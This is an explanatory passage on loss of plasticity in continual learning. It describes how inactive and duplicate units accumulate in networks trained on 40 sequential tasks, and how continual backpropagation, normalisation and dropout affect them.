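To look for inactive and duplicate units in practice, researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers on 40 tasks in a row, each with five classes of photographs. As training accuracy declined over the sequence, the share of inactive or duplicate units rose. Which of the two was more common depended on the architecture. Normalisation layers, which keep units' inputs in a range where the units respond, generally reduced both problems but could not separate exact duplicates once they had formed.

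Accuracy fell as duplicates increased, but this does not show that one caused the other. A more direct test used a regression task whose target kept changing. During the first half of five million examples, the network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, and its error rose while its units' outputs became less varied. Both trends reversed when Joudaki and colleagues switched to continual backpropagation, which keeps introducing fresh randomness. The damage was therefore reversible, but fresh randomness can help frozen units as well as duplicates, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Dropout, which had freed the artificial clones, gave mixed results on this task and sometimes made matters worse.

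Duplicates that form in training are usually close copies rather than exact, so gradient descent can in principle separate them again when the task changes. How long that takes depends on how strongly the loss curves downward away from the manifold. Joudaki and colleagues have not measured this curvature, and they do not know whether a network that escapes can then find solutions as good as a freshly initialised network can.
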